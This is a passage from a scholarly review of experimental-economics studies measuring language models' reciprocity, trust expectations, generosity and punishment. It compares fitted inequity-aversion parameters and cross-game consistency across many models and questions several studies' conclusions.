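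The fit also doesn't explain GPT's optimism, because a utility function takes beliefs as given. People's beliefs in this game tend to resemble their own behavior. The conditional cooperators in Zurich expected 67 percent of second movers to return cooperation, while students who always defected as second movers expected 35 percent. The true figure was 47 percent. GPT's beliefs may likewise resemble its own behavior, or its training text may describe people as more cooperative than they are in the laboratory.

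Adding a reciprocity parameter would not have helped much without a control with no earlier move. Miettinen and colleagues added one when they fitted their human data, using a version of the Charness-Rabin function in which misbehavior multiplies σ by a further parameter. They estimated that parameter at −191, which is meaningless because σ was about zero.

### Rewards and retaliation in GPT-4

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, tested GPT-4 on reciprocity more directly, although their results are now also dated. They adapted laboratory games designed for people, told the model to imagine it was a participant, and required it to reason step by step before choosing. They set the temperature to 0 and used 0.3 as a check. To separate motives such as charity and envy, they drew on Charness and Rabin's framework.

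One study found that GPT-4 rewarded cooperative behavior less than people do but strongly tended to retaliate against uncooperative behavior. Its choices also favored fairness more than people's do. The study found some indirect reciprocity too, which includes passing help on to a third party and helping others in order to gain a good reputation.

Positive reciprocity may be weak partly because, as described above, a model that already favors fair outcomes can't become much fairer after a kind move. The strong retaliation is harder to reconcile with the SAFE results, in which GPT-4 cooperated in 68.5 percent of cases after the other player defected. The prompts and payoffs differed, so at least one of the two findings probably doesn't describe GPT-4 in general.

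OpenAI's later GPT-4o can look like a strict reciprocator or like a player who ignores bad treatment, depending on the prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had it play sequential prisoner's dilemmas with instructions adapted from a human experiment. It cooperated in 98 percent of cases after the other player cooperated and in 2 percent after the other player defected. When it was given the exact instructions that people had received, it continued to cooperate even after defection.

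*GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* (Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues, 2024) reports a different limitation in GPT-3.5's advice, which responded to reciprocal concerns but not to strategic risk.

### The missing reciprocity parameter

No published study appears to have estimated an explicit reciprocity parameter for a language model released in 2025 or 2026, either in the Charness-Rabin function or in Falk and Fischbacher's 2006 theory, in which players get utility from repaying kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. Recent structural studies have estimated other parameters. Cook and colleagues fitted envy and guilt to choices that followed no earlier move, so their data can't be used to measure reciprocity.

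Lu and colleagues used games in which players respond to each other, but fitted parameters for envy, guilt and a "Kantian" weight, which measures how much a player considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They ran 50 sessions of 18 scenarios, covering prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games, and asked GPT-4o for its choices and its beliefs about the other player.

| | GPT-4o | People |
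|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.054 | 0.10 |
| Noise (λ) | 1.77 | 7.19 |

A later article by three of the same researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, describes the same design but reports different estimates. Its estimates for GPT-4o are a guilt parameter of 0.67, an envy parameter of 0.18 and a Kantian weight close to zero. Guilt is similarly high in both sets of estimates, but the later envy parameter is about five times the earlier one. The claim that GPT-4o is less envious than people therefore depends on which set one uses.

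Lu and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the payoffs, but their figures show one small pattern. In the dilemmas and trust games, we can calculate how much guilt (β) a second mover would need to return a kindness when defecting pays more. GPT-4o returned it at least 98 percent of the time in the nine scenarios that required a β below 0.45, but only 86 to 90 percent of the time in the three that required a β of 0.5 or more. We would expect this from a noisy chooser with a β of around 0.6.

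But a second mover in these games could come out ahead only after the other player had been kind, so guilt in the Fehr-Schmidt sense could arise only then. If kindness had raised GPT-4o's concern for the other player, the fit would have counted this as guilt. The same ambiguity affects the conditional cooperation rates of 25 models in the next section.

### Sending money because it pays

The first mover's choice in a trust game depends on how much they expect the second player to return, much as a generous ultimatum offer may reflect only a fear of rejection. If transfers are tripled, a player who cares only about money and ignores risk should send everything when they expect more than a third of the tripled amount back, and nothing when they expect less. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) summarizes human trust games in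 which second players returned 37.2 percent of the tripled amount on average. At that rate, sending $10 would bring back about $11.16, so a selfish player who knew the average would send everything.

The payoffs from cooperating and defecting were even closer in the Zurich experiment. There, 47 percent of second movers cooperated when the first mover had cooperated, and 16 percent did so when the first mover had defected. At these rates, a first mover would earn an average of 16.75 points by cooperating and 16.40 by defecting. The students' average guesses were 49 and 20 percent, which would give 17.25 points for cooperating and 18 for defecting. An error of a few percentage points is therefore enough to change what a purely selfish player does.

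Because Lu and colleagues asked for beliefs, we can make the same calculation for GPT-4o. In one of their trust games, not investing gives each player 30 points. Investing gives each player 50 if the other player returns the favor, and otherwise leaves the investor with 10. GPT-4o thought the other player had a 60 percent chance of returning the favor, so it expected 34 points from investing, compared with 30 from not investing. Given its stated beliefs, investing had the higher expected payoff in all six trust games. GPT-4o invested 97 percent of the time, but this isn't evidence of generosity because a selfish player with those beliefs would have done the same.

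One of the prisoner's dilemmas is more informative. Mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector got 90 and the other player 10. Given GPT-4o's average beliefs, cooperating first would earn about 32 points and defecting about 39. It still cooperated 94 percent of the time, so expected earnings don't explain that choice. The fitted guilt parameter could, because defecting would often leave the model far ahead. Or the model may not use its stated beliefs when it chooses. Lu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o cooperated much more than it expected others to.

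Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the dilemmas or trust games and expected little cooperation from others. Low expectations alone could explain their first moves. But as second movers, they already knew the other player's move and still chose the larger payoff for themselves, which is better evidence of self-interest.

### Recovering a model's expectations

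Yan and colleagues tried to measure each model's trustworthiness prior, the distribution of return rates it expects before seeing any evidence, without relying on a single direct question. They used iterated in-context learning, which feeds a model's predictions back to it as new evidence.

The researchers showed a model five past exchanges in which the first player had sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The model then predicted what share a new second player would return. They used this prediction to simulate five new exchanges, showed them to the model in a fresh prompt, and repeated the process 30 times. They ran 30 such chains from each of nine starting return rates between 10 and 90 percent.

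Suppose a model begins as if it had already seen second players receive $20 and return $7.50, a rate of 37.5 percent. The five exchanges involve $75 after tripling. In a chain that starts at 90 percent, second players return about $67.50 of this. The model combines the two and predicts (7.5 + 67.5)/(20 + 75), or 79 percent. The next exchanges use this lower rate, so the next prediction is about 70 percent. The predictions eventually settle around 37.5 percent, regardless of the starting rate. In the tests, the chains typically settled within 20 rounds.

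The chain recovers the whole prior only if each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior distribution. If the model gives the posterior mean every time, the predictions will have the right center but too little spread. The averages are therefore safer to interpret than the shapes of the distributions.

Yan and colleagues tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. GPT-4.1's distribution was closest to the human one, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns than people give. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each had two peaks, so an average would describe neither model well.

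GPT-4.1's average expected return also varied, from 29.8 to 44.7 percent, when the researchers described the sender as an AI, a doctor or a particular public figure. At the low end, a dollar sent would bring back 89 cents, so a selfish player would send nothing. At the high end, it would bring back $1.34, so the same player would send everything, with no change in preferences.

Yan and colleagues call the result a trustworthiness prior, but their prompt has the model imagine it is a researcher predicting what other people will do. To connect the prior with the model's own behavior, they had GPT-4.1 play the second player and used the prior to predict how much it would return. The model's prior predicted this only slightly better than the human distribution did, with a typical error of 0.119 as a share of the money received, compared with 0.127.

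### Changing expectations by training

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed a model's expectations through training and then observed how it played. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about how people use AI chatbots. The documents for each copy covered the same tasks, but users mostly wanted to help others in the prosocial version and mostly wanted to exploit them in the antisocial version.

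In the trust game, each model had $10 and could send any whole-dollar amount to another player, which the researchers tripled. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model how much it would expect back if it sent the full $10. With no information about the other player's past behavior, the prosocial models expected more back than the antisocial ones, whether the other player was a person, a user of AI assistants or an AI agent. The prosocial models also sent more to people and to users of AI assistants.

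This fits the idea that expectations drive trust, but other results don't. The researchers also showed the models ten past exchanges in which the other player had been either mostly generous or mostly exploitative. In some versions, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the other player still kept the rest.

| Average amount sent out of $10 | Prosocial training | Antisocial training |
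|---|---|---|
| Person with a generous record | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI user with a generous record | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device with a generous record | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person with an exploitative record | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device with an exploitative record | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The prosocial and antisocial models both expected an AI user with a generous record to return about $15 if they sent $10. A selfish player who ignored risk would then send everything, but the antisocial models sent less than half as much as the prosocial ones. The antisocial models may have been more cautious about the risk of getting nothing, or less willing to benefit AI users. Their forecasts may also have had little influence on their choices.

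Kumar and colleagues used a version of the game in which the other player could not return anything, to separate giving from expectations. The prosocial models still gave more to AI users on average, although results for the antisocial models varied considerably between training runs. The training therefore seems to have affected generosity as well as expectations.

The antisocial models sent almost nothing to a person with an exploitative record but $7.2 when a random device with the same record controlled the return. This difference may reflect reciprocity, since the models may have refused to reward a person who had treated others badly, and a device can't deserve punishment. But the models might also have expected more money back from the device, reasoning that its past returns do little to predict its next one.

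Some of the behavior fits neither explanation. After seeing a person act exploitatively in three exchanges, both kinds of model sent nothing. After seeing ten such exchanges, the prosocial models sent $4.3, even though they had more evidence that the person would exploit them.

The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B, another open-weight model. The prosocial version sent an unfamiliar person $3.4 on average, and the antisocial version sent $1.1. But the antisocial version expected slightly more back from sending the full $10 ($13.2, compared with $12.6 for the prosocial version). Inferring the two versions' expectations from the amounts they sent would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

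## Whether generosity, trust and punishment go together

A model with social preferences of its own should show them in more than one game. We can test whether models keep their rank across games, so that a model that gives more than others in the dictator game also contributes more to a public good. We can also test whether a single guilt parameter (β) and a single envy parameter (α) fit a model's choices in both games. People can pass one of these tests without passing the other.

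### How consistent people are

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had 72 people play an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game. Everyone played every role and learned nothing about the others' choices until the end. They calculated each person's α from their ultimatum responses and their β from the modified dictator game. Ross and colleagues later tried to apply this method to language models. Eleven people's answers did not yield clear values, which left 61 people.

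The Fehr-Schmidt function predicted roughly how many people would offer half in the ultimatum game, but not which people. It predicts that anyone with a β above 0.5 will offer half. In this group, 33 people had a β above 0.5 and 29 people offered half. But 11 of those 29 had a β below 0.5, and 15 of the 33 offered less than half.

The second move in the prisoner's dilemma gave the opposite result. With the payoffs in this experiment, anyone with a β above 0.3 should return cooperation. 41 people had a β that high, but only 23 people in the whole group cooperated, far fewer than predicted. Still, β helped predict who would cooperate, since 46 percent of the people above 0.3 did so, compared with 20 percent of those below.

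The table gives the correlations between all six decisions. With 61 people, a correlation below about 0.25 could easily be chance.

| | Dictator choice (β) | Ultimatum offer | Public goods | Dilemma, first move | Dilemma, second move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable offer (α) | −0.03 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| Dictator choice (β) | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Ultimatum offer | | | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
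| Public goods | | | | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Dilemma, first move | | | | | 0.43 |

Rejecting low offers, a kind of punishment, was almost unrelated to giving in the dictator game or contributing to the public good. In *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found the same pattern among more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, but cooperation did not correlate with punishing people who broke a norm.

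It would therefore be unfair to call a model inconsistent because it is generous but never punishes, or because it punishes but is not generous. For the various kinds of giving and cooperating, models should be compared with people, who show a modest positive correlation, between roughly zero and 0.5 in Blanco and colleagues' data.

### Cooperation, trust and bargaining in 25 models

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games last ten rounds. The prompt gives the number of rounds and the full history, and labels the options with neutral letters in random order. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other, themselves and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. They played each pairing five times. Nine larger models played only against the programs, once per pairing. All models ran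 at temperature 1.0.

The cooperation rate is an average over ten games: four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games and three other dilemmas about shared costs or resources. It ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, Affonso cites a human average of about 37 percent in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The models differed much less in games that reward coordination, where their success rates were between 62 and 85 percent.

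A trust index based on trust games ranges from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Affonso says this parallels the pattern in cooperation, but the averages by developer only partly support that claim.

| Developer (number of models) | Cooperation rate | Trust index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (6) | 55% | 0.57 |
| Alibaba (1) | 49% | 0.45 |
| Mistral (1) | 38% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek (2) | 34% | 0.41 |
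| Google (6) | 32% | 0.44 |
| OpenAI (8) | 28% | 0.40 |
| Meta (1) | 20% | 0.59 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.2, or about 0.9 without Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's only entry. That model cooperated less than most others but trusted more than the average Anthropic model, so "parallel" is a fair description only of the other six developers.

Affonso's view that bargaining is separate from cooperation rests on a game in which each player demands a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. In games between models, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent, whatever the cooperation rate. But those games left out the nine larger models, which include the only ones that cooperated about 70 percent of the time. Other figures are evidence against the view. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 percent and offered 40 to 50 percent in the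 ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more and offered less. The evidence for separate dimensions is therefore thin. A low demand, like a generous ultimatum offer, may also just reflect a fear of ending up with nothing.

Affonso asks whether a model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma also shows trust and makes fair offers, but neither the article nor its supplement reports any correlations between games. The closest result is a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many measurements. The first factor accounts for 24.8 percent of the variation and the second for 10.1 percent. These factors combine measures such as consistency and first-round choices from all kinds of games, so the first can't be interpreted as generosity.

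The study therefore provides some evidence about rank, mostly through averages, but none about size, because Affonso fitted no utility function. The averages also have problems. Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, and it accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in the 25 published rates. But sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average.

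The two groups of models also met different opponents, which affects comparisons between them. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 32 percentage points more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but its opponents had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds, compared with 50 percent for Haiku's. Both models almost always defected after a defection, so a less cooperative opponent lowers either model's average. If Opus had faced Haiku's mix of opponents and kept the same response rates, it would have cooperated about 49 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for Haiku, a gap of 12 points. The true gap is probably larger, because an opponent program that copies its partner cooperates more when its partner does.

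### Rank in three smaller studies

Three other studies publish enough figures to calculate rank correlations. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested four pairs of models, now several generations old. In each pair, one model reasons at length before answering and the other doesn't. Each model played every game 100 times, once per conversation, so its choices couldn't affect later games. In the public goods game, four players each decided whether to contribute their whole endowment, and the pot was doubled.

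| | Average dictator gift | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

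*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, and once in the ultimatum game. One model completed too few public goods games to be included.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) asked ten models to divide sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees and collected about 300 answers per model for each sum and game.

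| Games compared | Study | Rank correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma and public goods | Li and Shirado (8 models) | 0.88 |
| Dictator and public goods | Li and Shirado | 0.60 |
| Dictator and prisoner's dilemma | Li and Shirado | 0.29 |
| Dictator and ultimatum offers | Polachek and colleagues (10 models) | 0.45 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and public goods (first round) | Bin Tareaf (11 models) | −0.05 |
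| Prisoner's dilemma and ultimatum offers | Bin Tareaf | −0.27 |
| Public goods (first round) and ultimatum offers | Bin Tareaf | −0.34 |

With so few models, only the 0.88 is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, and even that assumes two versions from one developer are independent. The two studies of the prisoner's dilemma and public goods still differ sharply. Li and Shirado's models kept almost the same rank across the two games, while Bin Tareaf's did not keep theirs at all. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the dilemma but contributed everything to the public good. Qwen3-32B cooperated in 95 percent of dilemma rounds, but it contributed only 15 percent at the start of the public goods game and nothing by the end.

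Small models may have less coherent dispositions. Alternatively, Li and Shirado's two games may be too similar to be a hard test. Both offer a single choice between cooperating and keeping everything, whereas Bin Tareaf's public goods players named an amount. A model that has learned to pick the cooperative one of two options would get the same rank in both games, even if its choices didn't depend on the payoffs. The lower correlations with the dictator game, where a model also names an amount, fit this explanation.

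### Retaliation and costly punishment

Affonso's battery includes a third-party punishment game, in which an observer can pay to reduce an unfair dictator's payoff, but the article reports no results from it. It does report each model's response to the other player's last move, pooled over the cooperation games.

| Affonso's type | Models | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
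|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | 10, including all six from Anthropic | 63–93% | 2–9% |
| Grudge-holder | 3, all Gemini 3 or 3.1 | 63–84% | 0–3% |
| Moderate reciprocator | 6 | 48–67% | 7–24% |
| Weak reciprocator | 2 | 34–35% | 2–6% |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 2–13% | 1–6% |
| Anti-reciprocator | 1 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 14% | 22% |

The distinction between grudge-holders and strict reciprocators is weaker than the names suggest. After a defection, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about 5 times out of 181 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 7 times out of 172. Affonso compares grudge-holders to a player who never forgives and strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat. But a perfect tit-for-tat player never cooperates right after a defection either, so it would count as a grudge-holder by this measure. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what a model does after the other player resumes cooperating.

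These rates also don't isolate reciprocity as a preference. If a model expects a partner who has just defected to defect again, defecting pays more than cooperating, so it isn't costly punishment. A model may return cooperation to encourage more of it in the next round, or out of guilt combined with an expectation that the partner will cooperate again.

Cooperating in the last round can't bring later payoffs, and the models differ sharply in that round. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 54 percent cooperation in round nine to zero in round ten, and GPT-4.1 fell from 47 percent to 1.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 57 percent, compared with the 10 to 20 percent that Affonso cites for people. Gemini 3 Pro's earlier reciprocity therefore looks like a means to later payoffs, while Opus's does not, unless Opus didn't account for the game ending.

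Li and Shirado measured costly punishment of players who had failed to cooperate, either with the punisher (second-party punishment) or with another player (third-party punishment). GPT-4o, which contributed to the public good almost every time, punished in 13 percent of trials when it was the victim and in 98 percent when another player was. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated, yet it punished in 79 percent of trials as the victim and in 100 percent as a bystander. A gap between generosity and punishment is normal in humans, though it is odd to punish others for something one does oneself. The gap between GPT-4o's two kinds of punishment is more of a problem. Li and Shirado cite earlier research in which people who punish in one game tend to punish in others. Envy should also make a victim keener to punish than a bystander.

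In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, players could spend a point to take three from another player. This option lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. In human groups, it tends to raise contributions. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. The two that never punished, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, contributed the same with and without the option.

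The correlation is between spending on punishment and the change in contributions when punishment becomes available, so it doesn't show that heavy punishers are less generous in general. It also doesn't show which came first, since a group whose contributions are falling has more to punish. Bin Tareaf attributes the fall in contributions to how the models reacted to being punished, which was the opposite of how humans reacted. I suspect that much of the spending wasn't aimed at free riders, because every group consisted of four copies of one model, and without punishment most models contributed more as the game went on.

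### Whether one set of parameters fits

Comparing a model's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games tests whether their sizes are consistent, with almost no assumption about the model's beliefs. Suppose a model's favorite split in the dictator game, where the other player has no veto, gives that player 40 percent. In the ultimatum game, it should then offer at least 40 percent, because a lower offer would be no more likely to be accepted and, if accepted, would give an outcome the model likes less. This holds for any utility function over the two payoffs, provided the model prefers its favorite split to both players getting nothing and does not think generous offers attract more rejections.

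Half of the models in Polachek and colleagues' study fail. The table averages their results over the five sums.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
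| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

(The names are those in the article, but its list of API versions shows GPT-5 where the text has GPT-5.1, and Opus 4.5 where it has Opus 4.1.)

GPT-4 offered nearly half in the dictator game, where the responder can't refuse, and less than a quarter in the ultimatum game, where a rejected offer would leave it with nothing. No single pair of α and β values can produce both offers. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the lower five models don't grasp the strategic difference between the games. The prompts could also explain the result. They follow a human experiment whose instructions deliberately encouraged low offers, and both versions state that the proposer should offer as little as possible. Only the ultimatum version argues for this at length, on the grounds that a responder who wants money will accept anything above zero. A model persuaded by that argument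 would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it fully understood that the responder could reject the offer.

Both prompts also open by asking the model to respond as if it were human. When the researchers repeated that request at the end of the ultimatum prompt, Kimi K1.5's offers rose by about 30 percentage points, to the level of its dictator gifts. For that model at least, the contradiction may come from the wording of the prompts rather than from inconsistent preferences.

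Changing the size of the pot causes more trouble for the parameters, because the wording stays the same and the preferred share should not depend on the sum. As a dictator, GPT-5.1 gave 46 percent of 20 rupees, 13 percent of 2,000 and 47 percent of 200,000. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20 rupees, a fifth of 2,000 and half of 200,000. In both models the share falls and then recovers, which does not fit even a taste for fairness that weakens as the stakes rise.

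Comparisons are less decisive when a model's choice depends on whether it expects other players to cooperate. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor, so a Fehr-Schmidt player who expects everyone else to contribute will also contribute if β is above 0.5, the same cut-off as in the dictator game. DeepSeek-V3 gave 49 percent as a dictator but contributed only 23 percent of the time. Either it expected the others to free ride or a single β doesn't fit both games, and we can't tell which without knowing what it expected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking gave 32 percent as a dictator but contributed 93 percent of the time. A concern for the total payoff could explain this, since contributing doubles the money while giving in the dictator game leaves the total unchanged.

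Seemingly inconsistent choices are even easier to reconcile when a model plays copies of itself. Qwen3-4B contributed everything in Bin Tareaf's public goods game, which requires a β above 0.6, yet always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation requires only a β above 0.4. A high β is compatible with both results if each copy expects the others to contribute in the first game and defect in the second, since those expectations turn out to be correct.

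One of Bin Tareaf's models, Qwen3-14B, comes surprisingly close to fitting a single set of parameters. Bin Tareaf showed responders a fixed list of ultimatum offers out of 100 points. Qwen3-14B's acceptance threshold was 25 when the responder got nothing after a rejection, and 33 when the responder got 40 points. Bin Tareaf considers this only a partial adjustment, because a responder should reject anything below 40. That is right for a responder who cares only about money. But if the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, a responder with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 should have thresholds of exactly 25 and 33. In the first game, an offer of 25 is worth 25 − 0.5 × 50 = 0, the same as rejecting it. In the second, an offer of 33 is worth 33 − 0.5 × 34 = 16, and rejecting it is worth 40 − 0.6 × 40 = 16.

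Two parameters can often fit two thresholds, so this fit alone proves little. However, a β of 0.6 also predicts equal ultimatum offers and cooperation with a cooperative partner, and Qwen3-14B offered exactly half and cooperated in 85 percent of dilemma rounds. But the model also contributed exactly half to the public good in the first and last rounds of every run, which looks more like a habit of answering "half" than a weighing of payoffs. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut its cooperation by 58 percentage points. Testing whether parameters fitted in one game generally predict choices in another requires studies designed for that purpose, which the next section covers.

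### Extended reasoning and new versions

In all twelve comparisons in Li and Shirado's table, the reasoning model gave or cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart, although DeepSeek's drop in the prisoner's dilemma was only from 3 percent to zero. This is some evidence that a common disposition underlies behavior in the three giving games, since one change in a model shifts its choices in all three the same way. But we would expect the same pattern if reasoning simply helps a model find the highest-paying choice, which in a one-shot game is always to keep the money. The effects on punishment were less uniform. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less than their counterparts in all three punishment games, while DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished less in one and more in the other two.

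Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps before the public goods decision. With fifteen steps, its contribution rate fell from 96 percent to 33 percent. But GPT-4o had written the steps, and in one published example the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The rules of a public goods game don't require self-interest, so some of the fall may come from the model's own instruction to be selfish.

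The effect of reasoning nearly disappears in Affonso's repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without extended thinking and 39.3 percent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5 and 26.5 percent. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated more than V3, at 36.6 percent against 31.0. Cooperating can raise a model's own earnings when there are more rounds to come, so a model that reasons about its earnings has less reason to defect. Affonso's ordinary models also wrote out some reasoning before choosing, which makes the contrast between the two modes smaller. It is therefore too broad to conclude from one-shot games that reasoning makes models selfish.

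A model's cooperation also depends on its partners. When Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups for ten rounds, GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell and o1's rose until the two rates were hard to tell apart. A rate measured with one set of partners may not hold with another, even for the same version of a model.

Changes between model versions can be larger than any effect of reasoning. Affonso stresses a 33-fold fall at OpenAI, from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, and a sevenfold rise at Google. The OpenAI figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model, and the pattern is less clear when models of the same class are compared.

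| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest version to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50%, GPT-4.1 39%, GPT-5 6% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15%, GPT-5 2% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8%, 2.5 29%, 3 57% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56%, 3.1 36% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69%, 4.6 71% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70%, 4.6 72% |

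Cooperation fell and then recovered in OpenAI's full-size models, and its rise in Google's models reversed in the Pro line. Defection rose from about 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 94 percent in GPT-5 Mini, slightly less than double, not the 33-fold increase that Affonso warns companies about. The increase would still be bad for a company that switched models and relied on cooperation. Cooperation also varied between versions of the small models Bin Tareaf tested. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 percent of dilemma rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them.

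Only Anthropic's larger models kept a steady average cooperation rate, and each of those figures comes from one play per pairing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated at nearly the same rate overall, but in the final round, when their partner could no longer respond, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

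## Whether preferences fitted in one setting predict choices in another

We can test consistency more directly than by comparing ranks if we estimate a model's preferences in one setting and use them, without refitting, to predict its choices in another. If the predictions succeed, the fitted numbers describe the model's choices in more than one prompt.

In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to describe a model's choices in several games with a single weight on the partner's payoff. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Each model played every role 30 times in the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, a five-round prisoner's dilemma and a game about risk. The objective that best predicted the models' choices gave equal weight to their own payoff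 and their partner's. People also put some weight on their partner's payoff, but the estimate depended on the formula used. They also differed more from one another and were harder to predict than the models.

A player who weights two payoffs equally will maximize their total, but this doesn't predict choices that leave the total unchanged, such as how much a dictator gives or how much is returned in the trust game. GPT-4 gave exactly half every time as a dictator and as an ultimatum proposer, which is consistent with an equal weight but not explained by it. The investor's choice in the trust game is a better test, because each dollar sent becomes three and a player who maximizes the total should send everything. GPT-4 generally sent half. Mei and colleagues' weight therefore summarizes the models' overall generosity better than it predicts particular choices.

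### One utility function for games and one-shot tasks

Abels and colleagues ran a much fuller test in October 2026. They estimated preferences separately from three games and from a set of elicitation tasks, using the same utility function throughout:

U = m · [(1 − w) · own + w · other] − q · |own − other| + v · environment

Here w is the altruism weight, m is the weight on money, q is the weight on the gap between the payoffs, and v is the weight on an environmental outcome. A negative q means the chooser likes inequality. The absolute values of m, q and v must add up to one, because doubling all three along with the softmax noise would leave every predicted choice unchanged.

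In Fehr-Schmidt terms, the guilt parameter β equals w + q/m and the envy parameter α equals q/m − w. Since w can't be negative, guilt can never be smaller than envy, which is the reverse of the restriction Fehr and Schmidt imposed. A model with more envy than guilt would probably be fitted with w = 0.

Abels and colleagues turned utilities into choices using the rule described earlier, which allows for short-sighted planning, habit and lapses as well as softmax noise. If its discount factor is 0.8, a token expected two rounds ahead counts as 0.64 of a token now. If its repetition parameter is 0.7, the odds of repeating the previous action double.

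The researchers estimated all the parameters together by Bayesian methods. Their prior, a range of plausible values for each parameter, treated every altruism weight as equally likely but favored careful planning and few lapses. They then drew thousands of complete parameter sets, more often drawing sets that fitted both the prior and the observed choices. One draw might describe a selfish player who plans ahead, and another a mildly altruistic player who doesn't. The spread of w across the draws therefore includes the uncertainty about planning.

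Each game lasts one to five rounds, and both players receive 10 tokens a round. In the public goods game, a contribution can return different amounts to the two players. In the collective-risk dilemma, players may lose some of the tokens they keep if their joint contributions fall below a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much. The partner follows a script disclosed in the prompt, such as always contributing 5 tokens or copying the model's last move.

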